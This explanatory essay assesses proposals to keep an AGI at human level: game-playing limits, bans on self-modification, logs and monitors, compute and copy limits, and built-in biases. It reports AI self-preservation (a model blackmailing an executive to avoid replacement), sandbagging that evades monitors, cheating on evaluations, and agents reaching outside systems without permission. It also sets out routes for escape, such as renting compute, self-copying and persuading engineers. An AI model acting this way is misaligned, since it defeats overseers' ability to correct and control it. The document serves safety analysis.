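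OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, is similarly hard to compare with human players. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats reaction time as the key measure of human dexterity in the game and puts a typical visual reaction at about 250 milliseconds, but notes that reliable figures for professionals are hard to find. AlphaStar's average delay in the January games was already longer than that, so limiting it to human reaction time would not have removed its advantage in battle. According to Vinyals and colleagues, OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, but with simplified rules, a restricted choice of characters and no camera.

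### Weaker engines and human moves in chess

Chess allows a direct test of West's complaint, because websites have recorded millions of human games along with the players' ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured how often different programs chose the move that the human had played in positions from games on the site Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. They made nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, for players rated from 1100 to 1900. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players short of time.

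They tested two ways of weakening a chess engine. They limited how many moves ahead Stockfish, then the computer world champion, could search. For Leela, which learns by playing against itself, they used versions from different stages of its training. They then built their own program, Maia, by training a separate network on 12 million human games at each of the nine rating levels. Each network predicts the next human move without searching ahead.

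| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
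| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Limiting Stockfish's search made it easier to beat but did not make it play like a weaker human. The strongest version best predicted the moves of players at almost every rating, even though it plays far better than they do. Stopping Leela's training early did not make it play like a weaker human either. One middling version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia network, by contrast, best predicted the moves of players near the level it had learned from, and Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

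Maia plays like a club player because it learned to predict people's moves rather than to win. Too little training does not explain its level, since it uses the same type of network as Leela, which can go from random moves to superhuman play in 12 million games. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

For safety, a program's results matter more than its resemblance to human players, and shallow search did produce engines that ordinary players could beat. Resemblance also helps, since supervisors can more easily anticipate mistakes like their own. But limiting a program's search does not reliably limit even its strength. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, cite work in which a network reached grandmaster level without searching, after training on judgements that a strong engine had produced by search.

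### Maia's successors

Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input, so a user can make it play better or worse by changing the ratings. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extended the method from rating groups to individual players. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in 2026, matches 57.1% of human moves on a set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous record was 55.9%. *Matilda* (2026), which models stronger players and individual styles, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor available and describes a similar network for Go that imitates players of a chosen strength and era.

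A program that matches 57% of human moves still differs from people in many positions, but no program could match every move, because people play different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move matching because it checks only a single predicted move and so misses this variation.

Monroe and colleagues also put Maia-3's architecture into Leela, an engine that was already superhuman. The change added more than 100 rating points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in computer tournaments. An inspector who saw only the network's design could not tell whether it would play like a beginner or beat every human.

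A program that plays like a beginner may know much more than it uses. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They wanted to know whether the low setting removes knowledge or only changes how the program uses it.

To measure the network's knowledge, the researchers chose 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, that a computer can check for exactly. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. The network usually still represented a threat even when it was about to blunder by ignoring it.

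Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions the program had not seen in this training, so most of the ability had survived in the other 92% of the network.

The result is limited because the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting, so they recovered only the ability of a good club player, not superhuman ability. Maia-2 had also learned from players at every level, and a network trained only on beginners' games might have less to recover. Still, a supervisor who judged Maia-2 by its play at the lowest setting would badly underestimate what it could do after a small modification.

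### Passing for human in conversation

Early chatbots used mistakes to hide a lack of ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. The character gave judges a reason to forgive bad grammar and ignorance. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, which said "uh" while making an appointment by phone. Duplex didn't need the "uh" to make the appointment, but it made the call sound natural.

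Large language models have the opposite problem, since their knowledge and fluency can reveal that they aren't human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. The participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that responds to keywords, 22%. Style and social cues mattered more to these judgements than intelligence in the traditional sense.

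Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran a harder version, in which each participant talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to say which was the person. A program that is indistinguishable from people would win half the time. The researchers told two models to adopt a humanlike persona:

| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
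| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| ELIZA (baseline) | 23% |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 21% |

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable, so the test does not rank systems by ability. The persona probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, but they are also different models, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of the persona from that of the model.

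Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. It therefore exceeded human level at seeming human by acting less like a capable machine. A persona is only an instruction and changes none of the model's parameters, so anyone who leaves it out gets the model's usual knowledge and speed.

### From one game to general ability

Maia's developers could aim for a particular human level because chess has a precise rating system, engines that can grade every move, and records of what people at each level did in millions of positions. No records of similar size, sorted by skill, exist for tasks such as negotiating a treaty or designing a virus. Without them, a designer can make a system worse at a task but has no comparable way to tell when it has reached an average person's level.

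AlphaStar's limits were just as specific to its game. The program could act only through a layer of software that counted every action. A limit of 22 actions in five seconds has no obvious equivalent for a system that writes code, since one action might correct a spelling mistake and another might start a thousand programs.

These programs also do only one thing, so a limit on their play is a limit on everything they can do. A general system can use its other abilities to get around a limit. Suppose its designers hold it to a rating of 1100 at chess but let it write software and use the internet. If asked to win a game, it could download Stockfish and copy its moves. To keep the system at 1100, the designers would also have to restrict its ability to write software and its access to other computers.

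## Keeping the system from outgrowing its limits

A limit on chess strength fails if the system can download Stockfish. Similarly, a hardware limit can fail if the system rents other computers or copies itself. In 2018 Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed two measures to stop an AGI from rewriting its own code, but they proposed no specific defence against renting or copying.

### A rule against self-modification

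The more direct measure is to hard-code a prohibition, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy word as "you shall not rewrite your own code". In an ordinary program, a check could run before every file change and refuse any change to the program's own files. A neural network has no obvious place for such a check, because the code that runs it can be short and nearly all of its abilities lie in its parameters, where developers do not know how to write a rule by hand.

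Developers could instead put the rule in the system's instructions, or train the system to follow it, but the limit then works only if the system obeys. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A model that cheats on a test may also break a rule about its own files.

Enforcing the rule from outside the AGI would be safer. The operating system can block the AGI's program from changing the files that hold its code and parameters, much as an office computer stops staff from altering system files. This works until the AGI finds a security flaw that gives it administrator rights, which an AGI with the skills of a good security engineer might do. Designers could go further and store the parameters in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture.

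Any version of the rule needs a definition of "your own code". An AGI could leave its files alone and write a new program without limits, or train another network on its answers through distillation. To prevent this, designers would have to restrict its ability to program in general.

Extending the rule to parameters creates a different problem, because an AGI modelled on the brain would presumably learn by changing its parameters, as brains learn by changing their synapses. Its designers would have to allow the changes that come from learning and forbid the rest, even though both alter the same numbers. They could fix the network's size and learning procedure, but the AGI could still influence what it became by choosing what to study.

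### Encrypted code

The other measure is to encrypt the AGI's source code, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy say would make self-modification more difficult. They do not explain how the program would then run. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, but a processor also has to read instructions in order to carry them out. There are three main ways to deal with this:

- The computer can store the code in encrypted form and decrypt it when the program starts. Many laptops protect their disks like this. A thief who takes the disk gets nothing useful, but the code sits in memory in readable form while the program runs.
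- The processor can keep the code encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. Some processors and GPUs have a protected mode for this, known as a trusted execution environment, in which even the operating system sees only scrambled data.
- The computer can calculate with encrypted numbers and never decrypt them, a technique known as fully homomorphic encryption. Only someone with the key can read the result. The computer scientist Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009, but these calculations are still typically thousands of times slower than ordinary ones. If the factor were 10,000, a model that normally writes 100 tokens a second would need 100 seconds for each token.

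The protected mode is the most practical of these for a large network. But the AGI's program runs inside the protected area, so designers would also have to separate the network from the tools it uses. If the AGI can run commands, for example, those commands should run on another computer.

Encryption is also the wrong tool for preventing changes. It keeps code secret, but a program that cannot read a file may still be able to overwrite it. Developers normally prevent this with digital signatures. They use a private key to compute a short string from the code, and the machine checks that string before running the code. If even one bit has changed, the check fails and the program does not start. For an AGI, the signature would have to cover the parameters too, because changing a small fraction of them can have a large effect. Jiao and colleagues retrained 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters and restored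 most of the chess skill that the model does not show at its lowest settings.

Encryption is more useful against copying. If the key never leaves one chip, a stolen copy of the encrypted parameters will not run on any other chip.

### Why a ban might conflict with correction by people

The conflict with corrigibility that Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede could arise in at least three ways.

An AGI trained not to rewrite its own code might instead learn to keep that code unchanged. It would then have a reason to stop engineers from changing the code, and it might hide faults or resist an update. An AGI that only avoids rewriting its code itself has no such reason. The two would behave alike until an engineer tried to make a change.

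Corrigibility may also require the AGI to help correct itself. Suppose an engineer finds a fault and asks the AGI to write the repair, since it knows the code better than anyone. A strict ban on self-modification would forbid this. If the ban made an exception for authorised requests, the AGI could change its own code whenever it got someone to authorise the change.

Finally, measures that stop the AGI from changing its code, such as storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite, may also stop people from changing it. Digital signatures avoid this because whoever holds the private key can still approve an update.

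The conflict is therefore partly avoidable. A system that cannot change itself can still be open to correction, as long as people hold the key. But the AGI could then persuade those people to change its code.

### Whether a human-level AGI could talk people into it

Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply to this objection that their AGI would be at most as intelligent as a human, so it would lack the "social manipulation superpowers" needed to convince people to change its code.

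The reply is circular because it assumes the AGI is at human level to show that the ban on self-modification will hold, when the ban is supposed to keep the AGI at that level. The ban and the human-level limits could still support each other if designers got both right at the start. But if the AGI were slightly more persuasive than intended, it might get someone to loosen its limits a little, which could make it even more persuasive.

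It also greatly overstates the ability needed for manipulation. The phrase comes from Bostrom, and according to *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the reading group on his book, he calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Winning over one engineer doesn't require that. With ordinary human ability, prisoners have talked guards into helping them escape, and confidence tricksters talk people out of their savings.

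A patient AGI could also try many times. Suppose each request to loosen its limits has a 1% chance of success. After 100 independent requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If two people have to approve every change, and each independently gives in 1% of the time, the chance falls to 0.01% per request and about 1% over 100 requests. Requiring a second approval would therefore be a much better safeguard than assuming the AGI is unpersuasive, although two colleagues who hear the same argument may not judge it independently.

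AI systems that few people would call superintelligent can already out-persuade experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

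The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

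| Human persuaders | Average effect on agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the experiments with the public, the tournament performers and the debaters, no individual's estimated effect was reliably above the AI's. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

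Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to artificial stupidity. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was. Accuracy seemed to matter less, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

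This is good evidence that a speed limit can remove a superhuman ability. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, who were about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person, so it would exceed a limit set at the average person's level. It also wrote only about 35 words a minute. A limit of 10 bits a second, the rate of Zheng and Meister's fast typist, would let it write more than three times as fast.

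Even holding the AI to human length was difficult. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here ℓ is the new target in words, E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. If the debaters average 54 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target is (54 − 24) / 0.6, or 50 words. This corrects the average but still allows some long messages, much as AlphaStar's limits allowed bursts of speed. A safety limit would need to cut off every message at a fixed length.

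The experiments do not show that an AI could get an engineer to change its code. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with a policy, whereas an engineer could lose their job and would know that they were talking to an AI. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, an engineer would need to stay convinced only long enough to change the code. The results do undermine the inference that an AI must be superintelligent to be dangerously persuasive.

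### Logs and the treacherous turn

Supervisors might still catch an AGI that was manipulating them or preparing to escape. Bostrom calls the danger here a treacherous turn, in which an AI with bad aims behaves well while it is weak and stops pretending once its supervisors can no longer threaten it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy focus on an earlier moment that Bostrom calls "the conception of deception", when the AI first understands that people are watching and that it should hide its aims. Its behaviour may reveal those aims until then, but afterwards it looks safe whatever it wants.

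To detect a treacherous turn, supervisors would rely on the display of processes and computing power and on the permanent logs. Designers might also keep the AGI from knowing that anyone was observing it.

A permanent log is fairly easy to build. The AGI's computer can send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but has no command for deleting old ones. An AGI that took over its own computer could stop or falsify later entries, but the earlier ones would remain.

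Understanding the log is much harder. At the lowest level, a neural network's processes are multiplications and additions, and a list of them does not reveal a plan. The computing power used per task is easier to interpret. If the AGI spent ten times the usual amount on a simple question, a supervisor could ask what the rest was for. But the AGI could spread secret planning across many tasks so that none stood out. Even a log in plain English might be too long to read. Keeping up with a model that writes 4,500 words a minute would take fifteen people, each reading 300 words a minute.

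Supervisors would therefore need other programs to read for them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of how well such monitors detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Some monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning, while others, called probes, look for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, but the text monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both did worse on a larger model using tools in a complex task. AISI suggests that monitors confuse deliberate failures with genuine mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

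Artificial stupidity could make this confusion worse, because a limited AGI would make many mistakes by design. AISI also found sandbagging harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform. Training a capable AGI to imitate an average person would be similar, and might make its hidden abilities harder to find.

Some evidence from models available in 2025 is reassuring. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

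Hiding human monitoring from an AGI looks unrealistic. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, researchers put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Even without such clues, an AGI that had read about AI safety would probably assume that someone was watching.

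Logs can record a treacherous turn, but by then the AI may be too strong to stop. Under a human-level ceiling, an AGI that never became stronger than its supervisors might never get the chance to turn on them. It would then go on behaving well whatever its aims, as long as it could not gain strength from elsewhere.

### Computing power from outside

People with no unusual ability rent computers every day, so a human-level AGI could do it too. It would need an account, some money and an internet connection. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, a server with eight chips would cost $24 an hour, and an AGI that earned $50 an hour as a freelance programmer could rent two. The AGI could therefore use an ordinary wage to buy far more computation than its designers had allowed.

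To use a rented computer fully, the AGI would have to move its parameters there. The time this takes depends on its size and on how fast it can send data:

| Size of the system | At 100 million bits a second | At 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ bits, the suggested storage limit | 0.1 seconds | 12 days |
| 10 GB, the level above which storage is unsafe | 13 minutes | 250 years |
| 1.05 TB, the size of Mistral Large 4 | 23 hours | 27,000 years |

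A low storage limit makes a system easier to smuggle out because the system is smaller. Limiting its connection to Zheng and Meister's estimated rate for human behaviour, which is slower than an ordinary home connection, would prevent this for any system of a realistic size. The limit would have to cover every connection, including any that engineers use for backups. Encryption with a key that stays in one chip would add another barrier.

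AISI has tested whether AI systems have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. Its RepliBench tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. The tests are also simpler than the real tasks, and a real attempt would require a model to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI therefore judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In 2026, AI agents did reach outside systems without permission, and AISI disclosed one such incident from its own cyber tests.

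An AGI could also get help without moving. If it could message an unrestricted AI system online, it could pass on the hard parts of a problem and use the answers. Its own hardware would stay within every limit, and it would need only enough ability to ask good questions and recognise a useful reply. To prevent this, designers would have to control what the AGI can contact (boxing) as well as what it can compute (stunting).

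### Many copies within the limits

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. One could arise without an AGI escaping, because the owner of a human-level AGI could run more AGIs like it.

Suppose the owner runs 1,000 copies for a year. At human speed they do 1,000 years of work, and at ten times human speed they do 10,000. Copies also need no sleep or holidays. If they ran for all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 2,000 for an employee, both totals would be about 4.4 times as high.

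The total overstates what copies can achieve, because some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law, which here becomes

T = W × (s + (1 − s)/N) / v

T is the time a project takes, W is the number of years one person would need, s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, and v is the speed of each copy compared with a person. For a project that would take one person 1,000 years, with 5% of it in sequence, the results are:

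| Copies | Speed of each | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | human | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | human | 51 years |
| 1,000,000 | human | 50 years |
| 1,000 | ten times human | 5.1 years |

Going from a thousand copies to a million saves less than a year, because 50 years of the work cannot be divided among them. Making each copy ten times faster, however, shortens the whole project tenfold. A speed limit therefore still offers some protection against large numbers of copies when a project has many steps that depend on one another, but almost none when the work divides easily. For example, a million copies could spend as much time searching software for security flaws in a day as one person would in 2,700 years.

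Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He thinks systems with human-like skills that set out to disempower people would be "a civilization-level problem" if they were about as numerous as humans.

He expects such numbers because training an AI takes much more computation than running it. *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be over a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.

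The number of copies depends heavily on the figures assumed. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly what Mistral Large 4 needs to write one text, a copy uses about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year. The computation used in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would run about 300,000 copies for a year, which is as many workers as a very large company has. A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough for 300 million.

*Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* (2025), a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI population can grow in minutes by as much as a human one does in centuries, because companies already start as many copies of a new model as customers need. It accepts that these copies were not all working together in 2025, though companies used groups of them in parallel for the best possible performance.

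Coordination is the main difficulty for Karnofsky's argument. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a group usually has more communication overhead than a single fast mind. Among 1,000 copies, 499,500 pairs might need to communicate. Large organisations also tend to be slower than the people in them. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief at once, but the company may take months to improve its procedures against theft.

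Science may be an example of how little extra minds can add. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported counting the important advances in four published lists. He found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists had probably grown. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists cannot keep up with most of what others publish. Another commenter, who had done research on graphene, thought the problems had become harder. He had published a simple experiment early on, and each one after it had to be more complicated. He also doubted that science would move as fast as it does now with only as many scientists as in the 1700s.

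If the cause is harder problems, AI copies would slow down too, but if it is poor organisation, they might do much better than people. Bostrom's list of digital advantages includes shared memories and, because copies start out identical, similar goals. A thousand copies could begin a project with the same knowledge and no rivalry over credit. They would also have the same blind spots, whereas a human team benefits from members who know different things and approach a problem differently.

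Shared goals also matter for safety. AI systems that belong to rival companies have no obvious reason to side with one another against people, but this argument applies much less to copies of a single system. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that a patient, united actor with no opponents could eventually take over much of the reachable universe with only human intelligence. Copies with a common aim might be united in a way humanity has never been, though they would at first face human opponents.

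To prevent collective superintelligence, a designer would have to limit the number of copies of the AGI and how much they communicate. Chip-bound keys could help limit the number, because each copy would need a chip that held a key. The designer could also forbid shared memory and limit messages between copies to human speed.

A limit on computation would not keep the system at human levels unless it were very low. A model like Mistral Large 4, slowed to 120 words a minute, uses less than 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. A machine limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain, could do enough arithmetic for more than 3,000 copies of the model at that speed. Its owner could also buy a second machine, and only a legal limit on total computing power would prevent that.

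## Human biases as safety constraints

Limits on hardware and copies restrict how much an AGI can do without changing what it tries to do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest giving the AGI some human cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. Their 2018 paper lists fourteen that could make it safer, with the effect they expect from each.

### How an error could make a machine safer

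One reason the paper gives for building human biases into an AGI is that they would limit its intelligence. People often rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a good enough answer with little computation but fail in predictable ways. For example, after reading about a politically active woman called Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

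But heuristics exist because they are useful. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" to mean that people decide as well as their limited computing power allows. A machine with human-level hardware would also have limited computing power, and good shortcuts could make it more capable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) rejects a simple link between bias and ability in language models. If this is right, a designer cannot assume that adding a bias will make a machine less capable.

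The other reason is that some biases steer people away from costly errors. It comes from error management theory, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy take from evolutionary psychology. Someone who has to decide whether a danger is real can make two kinds of error. A false positive is reacting to a danger that isn't there, and a false negative is ignoring one that is. If p is the probability that the danger is real, reacting has the lower expected cost when

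p > C₊ / (C₊ + C₋)

where C₊ is the cost of a false positive and C₋ is the cost of a false negative.

Suppose that 5 out of every 100 coughing strangers have a dangerous disease. If avoiding a healthy stranger does 1 unit of harm and catching the disease does 99, it is worth avoiding anyone with more than a 1% chance of being infectious. Avoiding all 100 strangers leads to 95 errors and 95 units of harm, while avoiding none leads to 5 errors and 495 units of harm. According to the theory, evolution favoured people who make the less harmful error, even if they make it far more often.

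Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that such biases could produce an AGI that makes fewer errors, but the theory implies that it would make more errors and that they would do less harm. Human biases also evolved to avoid errors that harmed our ancestors' survival and reproduction, which may not be the errors an AI developer most wants to avoid. Positive illusions, one group of biases the theory covers, make people expect good outcomes more often than they should. An AGI with these biases might be too confident that it could escape.

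A designer could apply the formula without any bias. The machine would estimate p as accurately as it could, and the designer would set a very high penalty for harming people. The machine would then act cautiously without believing anything false.

### The fourteen biases

The paper cites Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases as the source of its fourteen, and most of them have no stated connection to error management theory. They fall into five groups by what they are supposed to do:

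| Purpose | Bias | What people do | Promised effect on the AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil dangerous plans | Planning fallacy | underestimate the time and cost of a task | cannot successfully plan a takeover |
| | Functional fixedness | overlook unusual uses of familiar objects | uses objects as people do and does not hack |
| Keep values fixed | Confirmation bias | favour evidence for what they already believe | keeps finding reasons to help people |
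| | Conservatism | change their beliefs too little after new evidence | keeps its initial values |
| | Mere-exposure effect | come to like what they often encounter | means well towards people |
| Favour inaction | Omission bias | judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful inaction | rates bad actions far below doing nothing |
| | Status quo bias | prefer things to stay as they are | prefers to leave its surroundings unchanged |
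| | Information bias | seek information that cannot affect their decision | thinks more and avoids errors |
| | Processing difficulty effect | remember better what took effort to read | prefers careful arguments to simple, harmful actions |
| Encourage deference | Bandwagon effect | adopt views because others hold them | acquires the values of its group |
| | Authority bias | give too much weight to authorities' opinions | avoids extreme opinions |
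| | Courtesy bias | give a polite answer instead of an honest one | avoids offence and aggression |
| | System justification | defend existing social arrangements | defends human values and does not promote revolution |
| Make it feel watched | Spotlight effect | overestimate how many people notice them | behaves the same with little supervision as with a lot |

Some of these effects do not follow from the definitions of the biases. The processing difficulty effect, for instance, concerns memory and does not make people prefer good arguments. Information bias leads people to waste time on facts that make no difference to a decision, so it would not prevent errors in that decision.

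People have all of these biases and some people still do serious harm, so giving an AGI the same biases at human strength can at most make harmful behaviour less common.

### Spoiling dangerous plans

The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross demonstrated the planning fallacy in 1994 by asking students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days and took 56. An AGI with the same bias might still take over, but later than it expected, which would help only if the delay gave people time to stop it.

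The bias could also encourage takeover attempts, because an AGI that underestimates how long a takeover will take will probably overestimate its chance of success. Suppose an AGI's true chance is 10% and it will act if it thinks it is more likely to succeed than fail. An unbiased AGI would wait, while one that believed its chance was 60% would try and usually fail. A failed attempt would at least warn its supervisors, whereas the unbiased AGI might wait until it could win. But if twenty biased AGIs each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

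An AGI could also correct for the bias, as project managers do when they compare a new plan with how long similar projects took. If its past tasks took 1.6 times as long as it had predicted, it could multiply its next prediction by 1.6.

Functional fixedness is more promising because finding a security flaw often means using software in a way its designers did not intend. In an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people had to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of drawing pins. Many failed to see that they could use the box as a shelf. People solved the problem much more often when the pins were outside the box, so the bias depends on how the objects are first presented.

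Many harmful plans use tools only in ordinary ways, so functional fixedness would not prevent them. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, which required only sending an email. Functional fixedness would also make an AGI worse at engineering and science, which often depend on finding new uses for familiar things.

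### Keeping values fixed

Confirmation bias would help an AGI that already believed it should help people to go on believing it. But if its developers had accidentally trained it to value something else, the same bias would help it explain away the evidence that it was wrong, so the bias is useful only to developers who have already got the values right.

Conservatism, which concerns beliefs about facts rather than values, has the same problem. The psychologist Ward Edwards studied it with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back. If eight are red and four are blue, the odds that this is the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴ to 1, or a probability of about 97%. People typically say 70% to 80%, so they revise the initial 50% in the right direction but by too little.

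An AGI with this bias would be slow to accept new evidence about anything, including evidence that its work was hurting someone. Its supervisors might have to warn it several times when one warning should be enough. The definition does not imply that the AGI would keep its values. Designers could try to build in a separate resistance to value changes, but the AGI might then resist correction too.

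The mere-exposure effect is too weak to fill the gap. People tend to like a face more after seeing it several times, but some still defraud or assault colleagues and relatives they see every day.

### Favouring inaction

Researchers have measured omission bias in people and language models. In a 1991 experiment, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill. In one version, he recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders the dish himself and the player says nothing. Many participants judged recommending the dish worse than staying silent, although the player's aim and the result were the same.

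*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and the other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. The bias appeared again in an experiment with 474 people and in another, with 491 people, that used everyday problems from Reddit.

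404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" no matter how the researchers worded the question. A user could therefore get opposite advice by asking "Should I stay?" instead of "Should I leave?" The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

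To find the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained to be a chatbot had both biases. The original version, which had only learned to predict text, and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This is encouraging for Trazzi and Yampolskiy because it suggests that training can give a model omission bias. But the developers produced the bias by accident while trying to make a well-behaved chatbot, and they also produced a tendency to say "no" that people do not share.

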